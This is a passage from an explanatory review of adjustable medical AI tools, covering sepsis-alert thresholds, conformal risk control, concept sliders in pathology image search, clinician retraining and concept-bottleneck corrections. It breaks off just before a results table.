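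Thresholds also differ within one organisation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on the new version, which Mass General Brigham ran silently on 198,494 encounters. A threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity overall, but the best threshold for patients admitted through the emergency department was 18. At 9, the model caught 82.4 per cent of cases, and 11.4 per cent of its alerts were correct. Under two other standard definitions of sepsis, only 6.8 or 5.9 per cent of alerts were correct. Even at very high scores, the share of correct alerts never passed 50 per cent, and net benefit was positive only for people willing to act at a low risk of sepsis. The model is therefore better suited to alerts that send a nurse to check the patient than to alerts that prompt antibiotics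 directly.

Epic suggests a sepsis score of 25 as a starting threshold for hospitals' own evaluations. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested that threshold at three hospitals around Boston, using the version of the model without local tuning. When they counted each hospital stay once, by its highest score, 14.5 per cent of alerts were right, or six false alarms for each true one. When they checked the score every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, about 4 per cent were right, or 24 false alarms for each true one. A doctor who would act at a 10 per cent risk would find the alert worth having by the first count but a nuisance by the second. The second count is closer to what ward staff experience, though it depends on the choice of an eight-hour window.

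Their breakdown by age shows that 23 per cent of alerts were right in the youngest group (under 34), compared with 14 per cent among patients over 69, even though sepsis occurred in only 0.7 per cent of the younger group's stays and 7.0 per cent of the older group's. Lower prevalence would normally mean more false alerts, but specificity was 99 per cent in the young and only 68 per cent in the old, many of whom score high with or without sepsis. Sensitivity was 35 per cent in the young and 67 per cent in the old. The single threshold of 25 was in effect a much stricter setting for the youngest patients than for the oldest.

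Many hospitals also mute further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this after calculating that an eight-hour silence would substantially reduce the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same silence lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm mutes a later correct alert. The findings are compatible because the first concerns how many alerts staff receive and the second concerns how well the remaining alerts track the disease. Hospitals can also adjust the length of the silence, and should test it together with the threshold.

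None of the 2026 evaluations measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of one study suggesting that they might. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) found that the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44 per cent lower after an alert was introduced. But it compared patients before and after the change, and used billing codes to identify them. If staff became more aware of sepsis and began to record milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen anyway.

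### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Hospitals usually pick a threshold, measure its sensitivity on past patients and hope it holds for new ones. With conformal risk control, the hospital instead chooses what share of cases it is prepared to miss, and a formula gives the threshold, allowing for chance variation in the sample. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2022) describes the method, which generalises conformal prediction. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, such as three possible diagnoses, large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. The calculation needs only scores and outcomes, so a hospital can do it for a closed model if the product reveals the score.

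With a target of at most 5 per cent missed, it goes like this:

1. Collect past patients who had the disease and whose records played no part in training the model. Suppose there are 199.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many of the 199 it would have missed. Call this m.
3. Calculate (m + 1)/(199 + 1) and keep the thresholds for which the result is 0.05 or less. Nine misses give 10/200, which is exactly 0.05. Ten give 11/200, which is too many.
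4. Of the thresholds that remain, use the strictest, because it raises the fewest false alarms.

The resulting threshold sits just below the tenth-lowest score among the 199. The next patient with the disease brings the total to 200. If that patient is like the others, their score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The alert misses them only if their score is one of the ten lowest, a chance of 10 in 200. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for this new patient.

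With fewer than 19 past cases, even a threshold that misses nobody fails the test, so the only way to meet the target is to raise an alert for everyone. For sepsis, the numbers are easy to reach. The Boston hospitals recorded 1,049 cases in eleven weeks, so collecting 199 would take about two weeks, though cases from two weeks in August may not be representative of those in January.

The same rule works for errors that come in degrees, such as the fraction of a tumour left outside an outline. Each past case gets a loss L between 0 and 1, and the condition becomes (L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the target. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) applies the rule to radiotherapy plans, which physicists check before treatment to see whether the machine will deliver the intended dose. It limits the error of passing a plan that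 would fail this check. *CARE* (2026) uses the rule to limit invented content in AI summaries of medical documents. For omissions, it needed a different procedure because it was choosing two settings at once. A hospital choosing an alert threshold and a silencing period together has the same difficulty.

### What the guarantee covers and what breaks it

The 5 per cent limit is an average. If many hospitals followed this procedure, each with its own 199 patients, their true miss rates would average at most 5 per cent, but about one hospital in 40 would have a miss rate above 8.4 per cent. A hospital cannot tell from the calculation alone whether it is one of these. The procedure also does not limit false alarms, so a poor model can meet the target by raising an alert for nearly every patient.

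The guarantee applies only to patients whom the hospital recorded as having the disease. The sepsis studies count only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, as Wong and colleagues note about their own study. The 199 patients therefore don't include anyone whose sepsis no one recognised, and an alert would be most useful for those patients.

The ranking argument depends on new patients resembling old ones. A change in prevalence alone does not break it, because the calculation uses only people who have the disease. The miss rate can stay at 5 per cent while the share of correct alerts falls sharply, as under setting A. The guarantee fails when the patients who have the disease differ from earlier ones. At the Boston hospitals the model caught 35 per cent of cases in younger patients and 67 per cent in older ones, so an influx of younger patients with sepsis would raise the miss rate.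 *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to data that shift in this way, but a hospital still has to notice or anticipate the shift.

A subgroup can do much worse than the average even when nothing has changed. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested the method on videos of gallbladder surgery, in which the system confirms that the surgeon has a safe view of the anatomy before cutting. The overall rate of false confirmations was 10 per cent, as intended, but among videos on which experts disagreed it was between 17 and 21 per cent. Giving errors on disputed videos 5 or 11 times as much weight hardly helped. Certifying the disputed group separately brought every certified risk down to 5.9 per cent or less, but one version of the system then gave timely confirmation in only 11 per cent of the cases where it should have, down from 33 per cent when only the overall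 risk was certified. Surgeons might switch off a system with the safer threshold because it would help them so rarely.

Better training can reduce the performance lost in meeting a guarantee. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) builds the risk target into the model's training and reports significantly better performance than adjusting a threshold afterwards. The method can also limit the average of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. It requires access to the weights, so only the maker of a closed product can use it.

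The standard rule requires an error that never grows as the threshold is loosened. Missed cases meet this requirement, but the share of false alerts can rise or fall from one threshold to the next, so a hospital cannot simply ask for "at least 20 per cent of alerts right". *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that such a target still holds approximately, with an overshoot on the order of √(log m / n) for m candidate thresholds and n past cases. Ignoring constants, the overshoot with 100 thresholds and 199 cases is about 15 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. With the same thresholds and 20,000 cases, it is about 1.5 points.

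Finally, the guarantee may not hold if a doctor raises the threshold above the value the formula produced. The system may then miss more than 5 per cent, and nobody can say how many more without going back to the data. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms but preserves the guarantee, because the system still catches everyone it would have caught at the higher setting. A control interface could therefore let staff lower a calibrated threshold whenever they like, but ask for a new calculation before anyone raises it.

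## Steering by region, example, concept and training data

A pathologist may want an image search to concentrate on one gland and ignore the inflammation around it, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. Google researchers built controls for this into SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), a prototype described in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019). The user submits an image of tissue, and SMILY finds the most similar images from patients already diagnosed. A pathologist deciding between two grades of prostate cancer can then see how colleagues graded similar-looking tissue.

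What counts as similar depends on the case, and can change while someone is working on it. A pathologist who helped with the design noted that inflammation might matter at one moment and be a distraction at the next. No fixed measure of similarity suits both moments, so a more accurate model would not solve this problem.

### Searching from a different point

SMILY passes every image through a neural network that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers (128 here) that summarises what the image looks like. The numbers work like coordinates, so each image becomes a point, and images that look alike are usually close together. To answer a query, SMILY computes the new image's embedding and shows about 15 of the nearest images in its archive. The team used a ready-made, general-purpose network, and SMILY's levers change only the point from which the search starts, not the network's weights.

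With the region tool, the user draws a box around a gland and the crop becomes the new query. The network accepts only certain proportions, so if the box is long and thin, SMILY outlines in red the area it will use. The team tested the tool on ten images in which the important gland took up only about a quarter of the picture. Two pathologists rated how much of the gland structure appeared in the results, on a scale of 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.3 with the crop and 2.8 without it.

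A box does not help with a pattern that runs through the whole image, such as tissue that pathologists describe as "silky". For such patterns, the user pins a few good results, and SMILY searches from the average of their embeddings instead of from the original image. This raised the rating from 2.8 to 4.6, but in 7 per cent of cases the new results contained less of the desired feature than before. Either the first results had included no good examples, or the pinned images also had other things in common. One pathologist kept pinning images with a lot of stroma (connective tissue), which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the search kept returning more of it until he used a slider to correct it.

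### The arithmetic of a concept slider

A concept is a clinically meaningful feature that a model represents, such as glands that have fused together. SMILY's network was never taught the concept of fused glands, but its embeddings still differ between images that have them and images that don't. Making a slider takes four steps:

1. Pathologists mark which images in a sample show the concept. For SMILY, two of them went through 100 images.
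2. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the embeddings of images with the concept from those of images without it. In two dimensions, this boundary is a straight line.
3. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the images with the concept, is V. Moving along V raises the classifier's score faster than moving the same distance in any other direction.
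4. When the user sets the slider to s, the query q becomes q + s × V, and the search runs again from there.

Suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of 128. The query is q = (1, 2), the direction for fused glands is V = (0.6, 0.8), and the archive holds image A at (1.1, 1.9) and image B at (1.4, 2.5). A is 0.14 away from the query and B is 0.64 away, so A comes first. The pathologist now moves the slider to 0.5:

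q + 0.5 × V = (1 + 0.3, 2 + 0.4) = (1.3, 2.4)

From the new point, B is 0.14 away and A is 0.54 away, so B comes first. The images and weights have not changed.

About 20 labelled examples were enough to find a direction with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 to the one found using all the labels. The team tested the sliders on 40 images and four concepts, and two pathologists rated the results without knowing which came from a slider. Their ratings for the presence of the concept averaged 5.4 with the slider and 2.6 without it, and the concept's presence increased in 99 per cent of cases. The slider therefore brings up more of the labelled concept, but these ratings do not show whether the images help with a diagnosis.

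### When a slider does something else

Another pathologist looked at the results without seeing the labels and tried to name each concept. The pathologist named most of them correctly, but for fused glands also named three other features, two of which tend to occur with fused glands. Some users who set the fused-glands slider to its maximum got images of harmless stroma, whose small dots resemble extremely fused glands.

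The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose small dots have their own direction, W = (1, 0). It overlaps with V, so moving the fused-glands slider by 0.5 also moves the query by 0.3 in the direction of dots. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this entanglement, and a clinician can't see it from the slider's label. High settings are also a problem because a nearest-neighbour search always returns a result, even when no image is close. At a setting of 5, the query would be at (4, 6), far from both images, but the search would still return one of them as the most similar.

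Negative settings also surprised people, who expected less of "fused glands" to mean separate glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands. The classifier had learned to distinguish fused glands from a random mix of other images, so moving away from fused glands could lead to anything in that mix. The team corrected this by training the classifier to distinguish fused glands from separate ones. A designer therefore has to ask users what they expect at both ends of a slider before choosing the training examples.

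Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that a concept's direction varies with the random examples chosen for the "without" side. The variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of those examples, so using four times as many roughly halves the typical deviation. But more examples do not disentangle two features that nearly always occur together in the archive.

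### Twelve pathologists and a plain list

Cai and colleagues then compared SMILY with a conventional search that only lists the most similar images. Twelve pathologists, with almost ten years' experience on average, each assessed six prostate images, three with each system. Their colleagues had previously disagreed about these images.

| Measure (scale of 1 to 7) | SMILY | Plain list |
|---|---|---|
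| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, and they trusted it more, which is a benefit only if the search is reliable. Accuracy did not change detectably (p = 0.55), but with only 36 readings per system, the study would usually miss a true difference of ten percentage points. The pathologists also had all the controls at once, so the study can't show which of them led to the higher preference and trust.

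Pathologists took a median of 86 seconds for each round of pinning examples and 15 seconds for each slider adjustment, according to the activity logs. Some moved the fused-glands slider back and forth to see where their case fell between grade 3 and grade 4, a distinction that depends heavily on how far the glands have fused.

Pathologists also used the controls to investigate the algorithm. When SMILY kept returning images of a precancerous change, one pathologist wondered whether the software was wrong or had detected something the pathologist had missed. To check, users removed the part of the image they suspected and searched again. If the odd results disappeared, that part had probably caused them. Users can run this test from outside the system, without an explanation from its maker.

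The same controls can mislead a user who already has a diagnosis in mind. A pathologist who suspects grade 4 and asks for more fused glands will see more grade 4 cases, because fused glands are typical of grade 4. The increase comes from the slider setting and isn't evidence about the patient. One participant worried about this, and Cai and colleagues suggest that the software could alert the user when a change has strengthened the case for a diagnosis they aren't considering. A simpler precaution would be to keep the original results visible next to the adjusted ones.

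### Image search since SMILY

Searching by region has become easier because hospitals can now use large models that other organisations have already trained on pathology slides. Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, searched an archive of 137 cases in Munich. When a pathologist chose the region, the best of four models had the right tumour type among its first five results 81.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the 12 types. The same model's figure fell to 74.7 per cent when software chose the region, so the pathologist's choice seems to improve the search. If the chosen region contains several kinds of tissue, the system searches for each kind separately, which avoids some of the problems of averaging them into one query. Roesel and colleagues have not yet tested whether searching this way improves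 pathologists' diagnoses.

*RadIR* (2025) lets the user restrict a search of chest X-rays or CT scans to one anatomical structure. For a man with enlarged breast tissue, the restricted search found another man with the same condition, while an unrestricted search returned a woman. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025), a doctor can steer the diagnosis by drawing a box around an important area, and the model recalculates its result with more weight on that area. If the model has mistaken a nodule for a mass, however, drawing a box around the nodule strengthens the mistake, so the doctor has to reject the finding instead.

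The best evidence that image search can improve accuracy comes from a small study in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025). Four pathologists read 50 slides, and their mean accuracy rose from 51 per cent without the search to 81 per cent with it. They read the slides without the search first, so familiarity with the slides may account for part of the gain. The study did not test controls for steering the search.

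### Concept sliders on newer medical models

SMILY needed labelled images for every slider. Newer work often uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. People or another model then work out what each feature represents. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), searching with only the five most active features of each image kept 97.7 per cent of the quality of searching with full embeddings. Those five features could plausibly fit on a screen as sliders.

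A single feature may not be enough to represent a kind of tissue, so *SCALE* (2026) steers pathology slides towards the whole pattern of features typical of a chosen concept to see how the result would change. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders learn different features when retrained on the same data. After an update, a maker would have to check that each slider still matches its label.

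The most detailed results concern models that write chest X-ray reports. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) switched off individual features in three such models and measured how the errors changed. They then suppressed features that caused errors and amplified those that prevented them, without changing the models' weights. A single number sets the strength of the intervention, much like a slider, and if it is too high, the reports become incoherent.

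On RadVLM, one of the models, the intervention improved every automatic quality score. But across 3,314 X-rays, the reports missed 654 fewer findings and included 1,112 more false ones, and serious errors rose by 635 in total. The main score still went up because its formula rewards a recovered finding more than it penalises a false one. On X-rays from another collection, the same settings reduced serious errors by 713. A hospital would therefore need to count missed and false findings on its own X-rays before choosing the intervention's strength, just as it would for a threshold. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran these tests offline, and no radiologist used the control.

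### From one search to every later patient

If a pathologist moves a SMILY slider too far, the harm is limited to one set of results, and moving the slider back undoes the change. Retraining, by contrast, alters the model's weights, so it affects every later patient, including those whose doctors had no part in the change.

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, which found no difference in trust between manual and automated steering, also measured whether clinicians improved the model. The 74 participants were doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees, and they worked with a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from eight variables, such as glucose and body mass index. Half of them controlled the training data by hand, choosing which variables to include and setting upper and lower limits on the values. The other half could only approve corrections that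 an algorithm proposed. Both groups had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

With manual control, 84 per cent of participants improved their model's accuracy, compared with 67 per cent of those with automated correction. Manual control took more clicks. Some participants made the model worse, and one considered direct changes to medical data too risky.

The result supports letting clinicians contribute to the training data, but not letting them put the retrained model straight into use. A clinician who retrains repeatedly and checks only one accuracy score may choose a version that scored well by chance. The paper warns of overfitting and bias, and recommends approval by colleagues and a way to return to an earlier version.

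A better overall score can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose a doctor sets an age limit that removes patients over 60 from the training data because their records are messy. On 1,000 test patients, accuracy rises from 80 to 82 per cent among the 900 younger ones and falls from 75 to 65 per cent among the 100 older ones. The doctor sees an improvement, because the model now gets 803 patients right instead of 795, even though it gets 10 more of the older patients wrong.

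In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a clinical team in San Francisco and Oakland guided an AI agent as it built a model to detect brain injury in children. After each round, the team could rewrite the instructions, exclude patients or change how much weight each patient carried. By the third round, the model's AUROC was 0.90 overall, but 0.93 at the Oakland hospital and only 0.71 at the other site, which had supplied a quarter of the patients. After the team gave the two sites equal weight, the AUROC rose to 0.80 at the smaller site and stayed at 0.93 in Oakland.

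An earlier round had shown that a clinician who keeps the version with the highest score may keep a faulty one. The first model relied partly on whether the notes mentioned a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn from the scan that the model was meant to help them decide on. Many of the children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis. When the team removed these children, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.90, but the model was now suited to patients who had not yet been diagnosed.

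### Learning from corrections to nasal cells

Some systems collect training data from users' everyday corrections. Rhino-Cyt sorts cells from the lining of the nose into nine types, which helps doctors diagnose allergies and inflammation. In *A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology*, Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues (2024) redesigned the system so that users could correct both a cell's label and the written explanation for that label. If the explanation describes a cell as red and the doctor sees purple, the doctor can change the colour.

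This is possible because the model has two stages. Neural networks first recognise features such as colour, and a decision tree then uses those features to choose the cell type. A corrected label becomes training data for the tree, and a corrected feature becomes training data for the network that misread it. Users can also switch off a feature that the tree has wrongly learned to rely on.

Nine physicians compared the redesigned version with the original. Workload, acceptance and trust did not differ significantly, though a sample of nine could detect only a large difference. Very few physicians edited an explanation. Some could not tell which of several cells in the picture an explanation referred to, and experienced doctors saw little point in correcting a description when they could look at the cell. Relabelling a cell took two clicks in the new version, up from one in the original, and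 fewer users completed it.

One physician raised a problem that affects any system of this kind. An expert may be sure that a cell is not an eosinophil without knowing what it is. If the software requires a new label, the expert has to guess, and the guess becomes training data. A "not this type" option would record only what the expert knows. Desolda and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not fully examine what happens when a user wrongly disagrees with the system. Retraining would then teach the model the user's mistake.

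Nobody has yet shown that these corrections improve Rhino-Cyt. The team prepared the system's output specially for the test, so they did not measure how the physicians' edits affected later results. *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) describes a later interface that logs every edit and uses the log to start retraining, but leaves user studies and accuracy measurements to future work.

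### Testing a retrained model before release

Corrections from users should therefore go into a queue, not directly into the model. A second expert can check them, and the maker can retrain a copy while the existing version stays in use. Both versions should then be tested on the same patients, none of whose data was used in the corrections, with separate results for each site and for groups such as older patients. The hospital also has to set its thresholds again, because a score of 0.4 may mean something different in the new version, and any statistical guarantee applied only to the old scores. If the new version passes, the maker should keep the old one available in case problems appear later.

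Retraining only a small part of the model makes this easier to manage but does not remove the need for it. *Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) added a layer of concepts to an existing model for ovarian ultrasound and retrained only the final step, using cases in which changing a concept had corrected the result. Accuracy rose from 74.0 to 75.3 per cent on unfamiliar data and stayed at 85.0 per cent on familiar data, where the original model, without the added layer, had reached 89.0 per cent. A hospital that compared only the versions before and after retraining would miss this four-point drop.

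### What a maker can offer without revealing the weights

All of these levers are compatible with secret weights, but they require different things from the maker.

| Lever | What it changes | Who it affects | What the maker has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping a region | The query | The current case | A way to submit part of an image |
| Pinning examples | The query | The current case | A search that accepts several images |
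| Concept slider in a search | The query | The current case | Ready-made sliders, or access to embeddings |
| Steering strength for written reports | Calculations inside the model | Every report until someone resets it | A built-in control with a tested range |
| Corrected labels or training data | The weights | Every later patient | Retraining, and both versions for comparison |

A hospital can often crop images without the maker's help. To make its own concept sliders, it would need the maker to return the embedding of each image and to accept an altered embedding as a query. The hospital could then build a slider with a linear classifier and some labelled images. The maker may hesitate to provide these functions, because a large collection of images and their embeddings could help a competitor train an imitation. The maker could instead ask the hospital for labelled examples and build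 the slider itself.

Steering a written report is harder to add from outside because the software has to intervene while the model is producing the text. The concept layer that Thapa and colleagues describe as a plug-in also needs data from inside the model, taken just before its final step, so a hospital could not attach it to a closed product. The maker can do all the retraining itself. The hospital sends its corrections and receives a new version without needing to see the weights, but it needs to compare both versions on its own patients' data before agreeing to switch.

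## Correcting the findings a diagnosis is built on

A concept slider changes which images a search returns and leaves the diagnosis to the pathologist. Other systems let a doctor change the findings the software uses to compute a diagnosis. Suppose a program grades the arthritis in a knee X-ray and lists a bone spur among its findings, but the radiologist can see that the "spur" is a flaw in the image. She changes the finding to "none", and the program recalculates the grade. This change, called a concept correction, affects only the current patient and does not change the model's weights.

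### A model in two parts

The program can do this because its model has two parts. One part, g, turns the image x into a value for each concept on a fixed list. The other part, f, computes the result y from those values alone:

y = f(g(x))

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, named the design after the narrow passage between its two parts, through which all information about the image must pass. Because f computes the diagnosis from the findings alone, a corrected finding affects the diagnosis in the same way as a predicted one. Other designs can look identical on screen. If a network predicts the findings and the diagnosis in parallel, overwriting a finding does not change the diagnosis, because the diagnosis was never computed from it.

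The original test used 36,369 data points from a study of people at risk of knee arthritis. Radiologists had recorded ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and an overall grade from 0 to 3. The concept model's typical error (root-mean-square) was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for a standard network that went straight from image to grade. Going through the concepts therefore didn't reduce accuracy on knees, but it did on a second task, telling 200 bird species apart, where the best concept model was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time and the standard network 17.5 per cent.

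Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways, which respond differently to corrections.

| Training | What f learns from | Error before corrections | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The radiologists' concept values | 0.435 | Lowest error of the three once all ten concepts are right |
| Sequential | The values that a finished g predicts | 0.418 | Helpful, but less so when all ten are right |
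| Joint | The values g predicts while both parts train together | 0.418 | Helpful only if training gives the concepts enough weight |

With independent training, f, which predicts the grade from the findings, is trained only on true values, so a corrected list resembles its training data and a list of g's predicted findings does not. With sequential training, f can learn to compensate for g's usual mistakes, which helps as long as nobody corrects them. Joint training minimises the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the findings, where the developer chooses λ. With λ at 1, corrections improved the grades. With λ at 0.01, the value labelled "bone spur" no longer matched what radiologists mean by the term, and replacing the model's findings with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. A hospital whose doctors will make many corrections should therefore ask the maker how it trained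 the model.

When training went well, correcting only two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues had ranked the concepts beforehand on separate data, and a product could use such a ranking to show radiologists which findings to check first. They also found, but could not explain, that corrections helped less when f was a simple weighted sum instead of a small neural network, although the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. A hospital therefore can't judge from accuracy alone how much its doctors' corrections will improve a model's predictions.

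A correction also does not show what would happen if the patient's condition changed. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help predict the arthritis grade without causing the arthritis. A doctor who sets "swelling" to zero and sees a lower grade learns how the model uses swelling, but not whether treating the swelling would help the knee.

### How a true correction can mislead

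Suppose a breast-ultrasound model uses two concepts, each of which is 0 or 1, and computes

score = −1 + 3 × (irregular margin) + 2 × (shadowing)

It then turns the score into a probability of cancer, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The lesion is malignant, with an irregular margin and no shadowing, but the model gets both findings wrong.

| Findings used | Margin | Shadowing | Score | Probability of cancer |
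|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Shadowing corrected | 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Margin corrected | 1 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Both corrected | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The model's two mistakes had partly cancelled out. If a radiologist correctly removes the shadowing, the predicted probability of cancer falls from 73 to 27 per cent. If she then corrects the margin, it rises to 88 per cent, which is better than the original estimate. But at 27 per cent, nothing on the screen shows that a second mistake remains, and she may well stop there because the lower figure seems to confirm that she was right to doubt the software.

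*TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept model that compares two MR scans of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and assigns the patient to one of four categories of response to treatment. The model estimates the tumour's volume on each scan and calculates the rest by the standard rules, under which a 40 per cent increase in volume counts as progression. If a doctor corrects a volume, the model updates the percentage change.

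On 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients, the model had a macro F1 score of 0.477 without corrections. (Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category equal weight.) Tarek and colleagues then corrected up to eight concepts per case. The score averaged 0.576 when they corrected the most helpful concepts first and 0.392 when they picked concepts at random. With random picks, it fell below the uncorrected score after more than two corrections. They had worked out the better order separately for each fifth of the data, using the benefit they measured on that same fifth, so a doctor with a new patient would probably not have such a good order to follow.

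Tarek and colleagues attribute the drop to inconsistencies between linked values. Suppose a tumour has grown from 10 to 12 cubic centimetres, which counts as stable, and the model estimates the two volumes as 7 and 8.4. Both estimates are 30 per cent too low, but they give the correct growth of 20 per cent. If a doctor corrects only the later volume, the software compares 12 with 7, calculates growth of 71 per cent and flags progression. An interface could prevent this by prompting the doctor to check both volumes before the software recalculates growth.

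The model did badly with random corrections even though Tarek and colleagues had prepared it for them. During training, they often replaced predicted measurements with reference values and penalised the model when its answer changed. Without that penalty, the score in their best round fell from 0.70 to 0.35.

Corrections caused fewer problems in dermatology. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, replaced a model's skin findings with expert labels, one at a time. Accuracy rose from 73.9 per cent to 75.6 per cent after one correction and 82.8 per cent after 18, without falling at any step. Skin findings such as a crust or a nodule are not calculated from one another, which may be why correcting only some of them did not lower accuracy.

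### What a concept score can hide

The second part of a concept model can use only the concepts on its list, and most lists leave something out. Tarek and colleagues applied the official size thresholds directly to the reference measurements and scored only 0.346, missing all 26 complete responses and 41 per cent of progressions. They think the experts who assigned the categories had also considered information that the measurements don't include, such as steroid treatment and the patient's general condition.

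Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) could study missing concepts more exactly in *Measuring What Matters* because they invented the data. Their models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types by features such as the shape of the feet. When the concept list included only six of the ten kinds of foot, the model got 85.7 per cent right even after someone had corrected every concept on the list, while an ordinary network without concepts got 88 per cent. Correcting the listed concepts cannot add a finding that the list leaves out.

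Training can make up for a gap like this by packing extra information into the concept scores, which researchers call leakage. For example, an ultrasound model with no concept for blood flow could learn to score an irregular margin 0.7 when the blood flow looks harmless and 0.9 when it looks suspicious. The screen shows "irregular margin" in both cases, but f uses the difference. If a doctor confirms the finding and the software sets the score to exactly 1, f loses the information about blood flow.

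Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage by "correcting" each model with its own answers, rounding every score above 0.5 to "present" and every other score to "absent". This changed no findings, so a model without leakage should lose little accuracy. For models whose concepts came from automatic labelling, accuracy dropped about as much as it did with true corrections. One of these models fell from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent when every concept was set to its true value. Two real datasets showed the same kind of drop. If a product lets users confirm findings, a hospital can run this test without access to the model's internals. It would confirm everything the software has already found in a few hundred old cases and check how often the diagnosis changes.

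Some developers instead provide an open side channel, which passes f a set of unlabelled numbers taken from the image along with the concepts. These numbers make up for an incomplete list of concepts. The doctor can correct the concepts but not these numbers. If the numbers compensate for a mistake that g often makes, they will still do so after the doctor has corrected it, and the result may get worse.

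Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that leakage is harmless if the side channel holds everything relevant that the concepts lack and the information belonging to each concept stays in that concept's own score. In October of that year, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that these two conditions are not enough. They constructed cases in which the second condition holds exactly, the first comes arbitrarily close to holding, and correcting a concept still increases the average error by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

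To measure how often corrections make the result worse, Verghese and colleagues trained models with side channels on photographs of birds, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. An existing remedy trains the model to do well once every concept is right. It worked when all the concepts were corrected, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the model was at some point worse than with no corrections. When they added a penalty for any single correction that makes the result worse, the figure fell to 51.4 per cent. They found more harm when the concept list left out more.

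These percentages sound worse than they are, because an order counts as harmful even if the average result gets only slightly worse at one point. At the worst point, the probability the model gave the right species was typically only about half a per cent lower, in relative terms, than before any correction. But this is also an average over all the pictures, so it can hide much larger harm in single cases. The study included no medical images.

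### Less harm, but also less help

A penalty on harmful corrections seems an obvious thing to want in a medical product. In November 2026, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, showed that such training can reduce harm without making the corrected diagnoses any better. Their audit measures the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right diagnosis. For each correction they record how much the loss changes. Harm is the average of the increases, counting each decrease as zero, and useful gain is the average of the decreases, counting each increase as zero. It follows that

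loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

In the ultrasound example above, correcting the shadowing alone raises the loss by 1.00, from 0.31 to 1.31. Correcting the margin alone lowers it by 0.30. Averaged over these two corrections, harm is 0.50 and useful gain is 0.15.

A model can reduce harm under this formula in two ways without improving any diagnosis. The first is to respond less to every correction. In the extreme case, corrections have no effect, and both harm and gain are zero. The second is to start from a worse prediction. If another model gave the same malignant lesion a 40 per cent probability of cancer, and correcting the shadowing lowered this to 27 per cent, its harm would be about 0.4 instead of 1.00, even though the radiologist would see the same misleading 27 per cent.

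Lai and colleagues tested this on three collections of breast-ultrasound images. The concepts were six descriptors from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging, such as the shape and margin of the lesion. They compared models trained to keep the average loss low across the possible sets of corrections with models trained to keep the worst loss low. To compare only the responses to corrections, they gave both kinds of model the same starting prediction, taken from the model trained on the average. These are the results for models that were trained and tested on the same collection:

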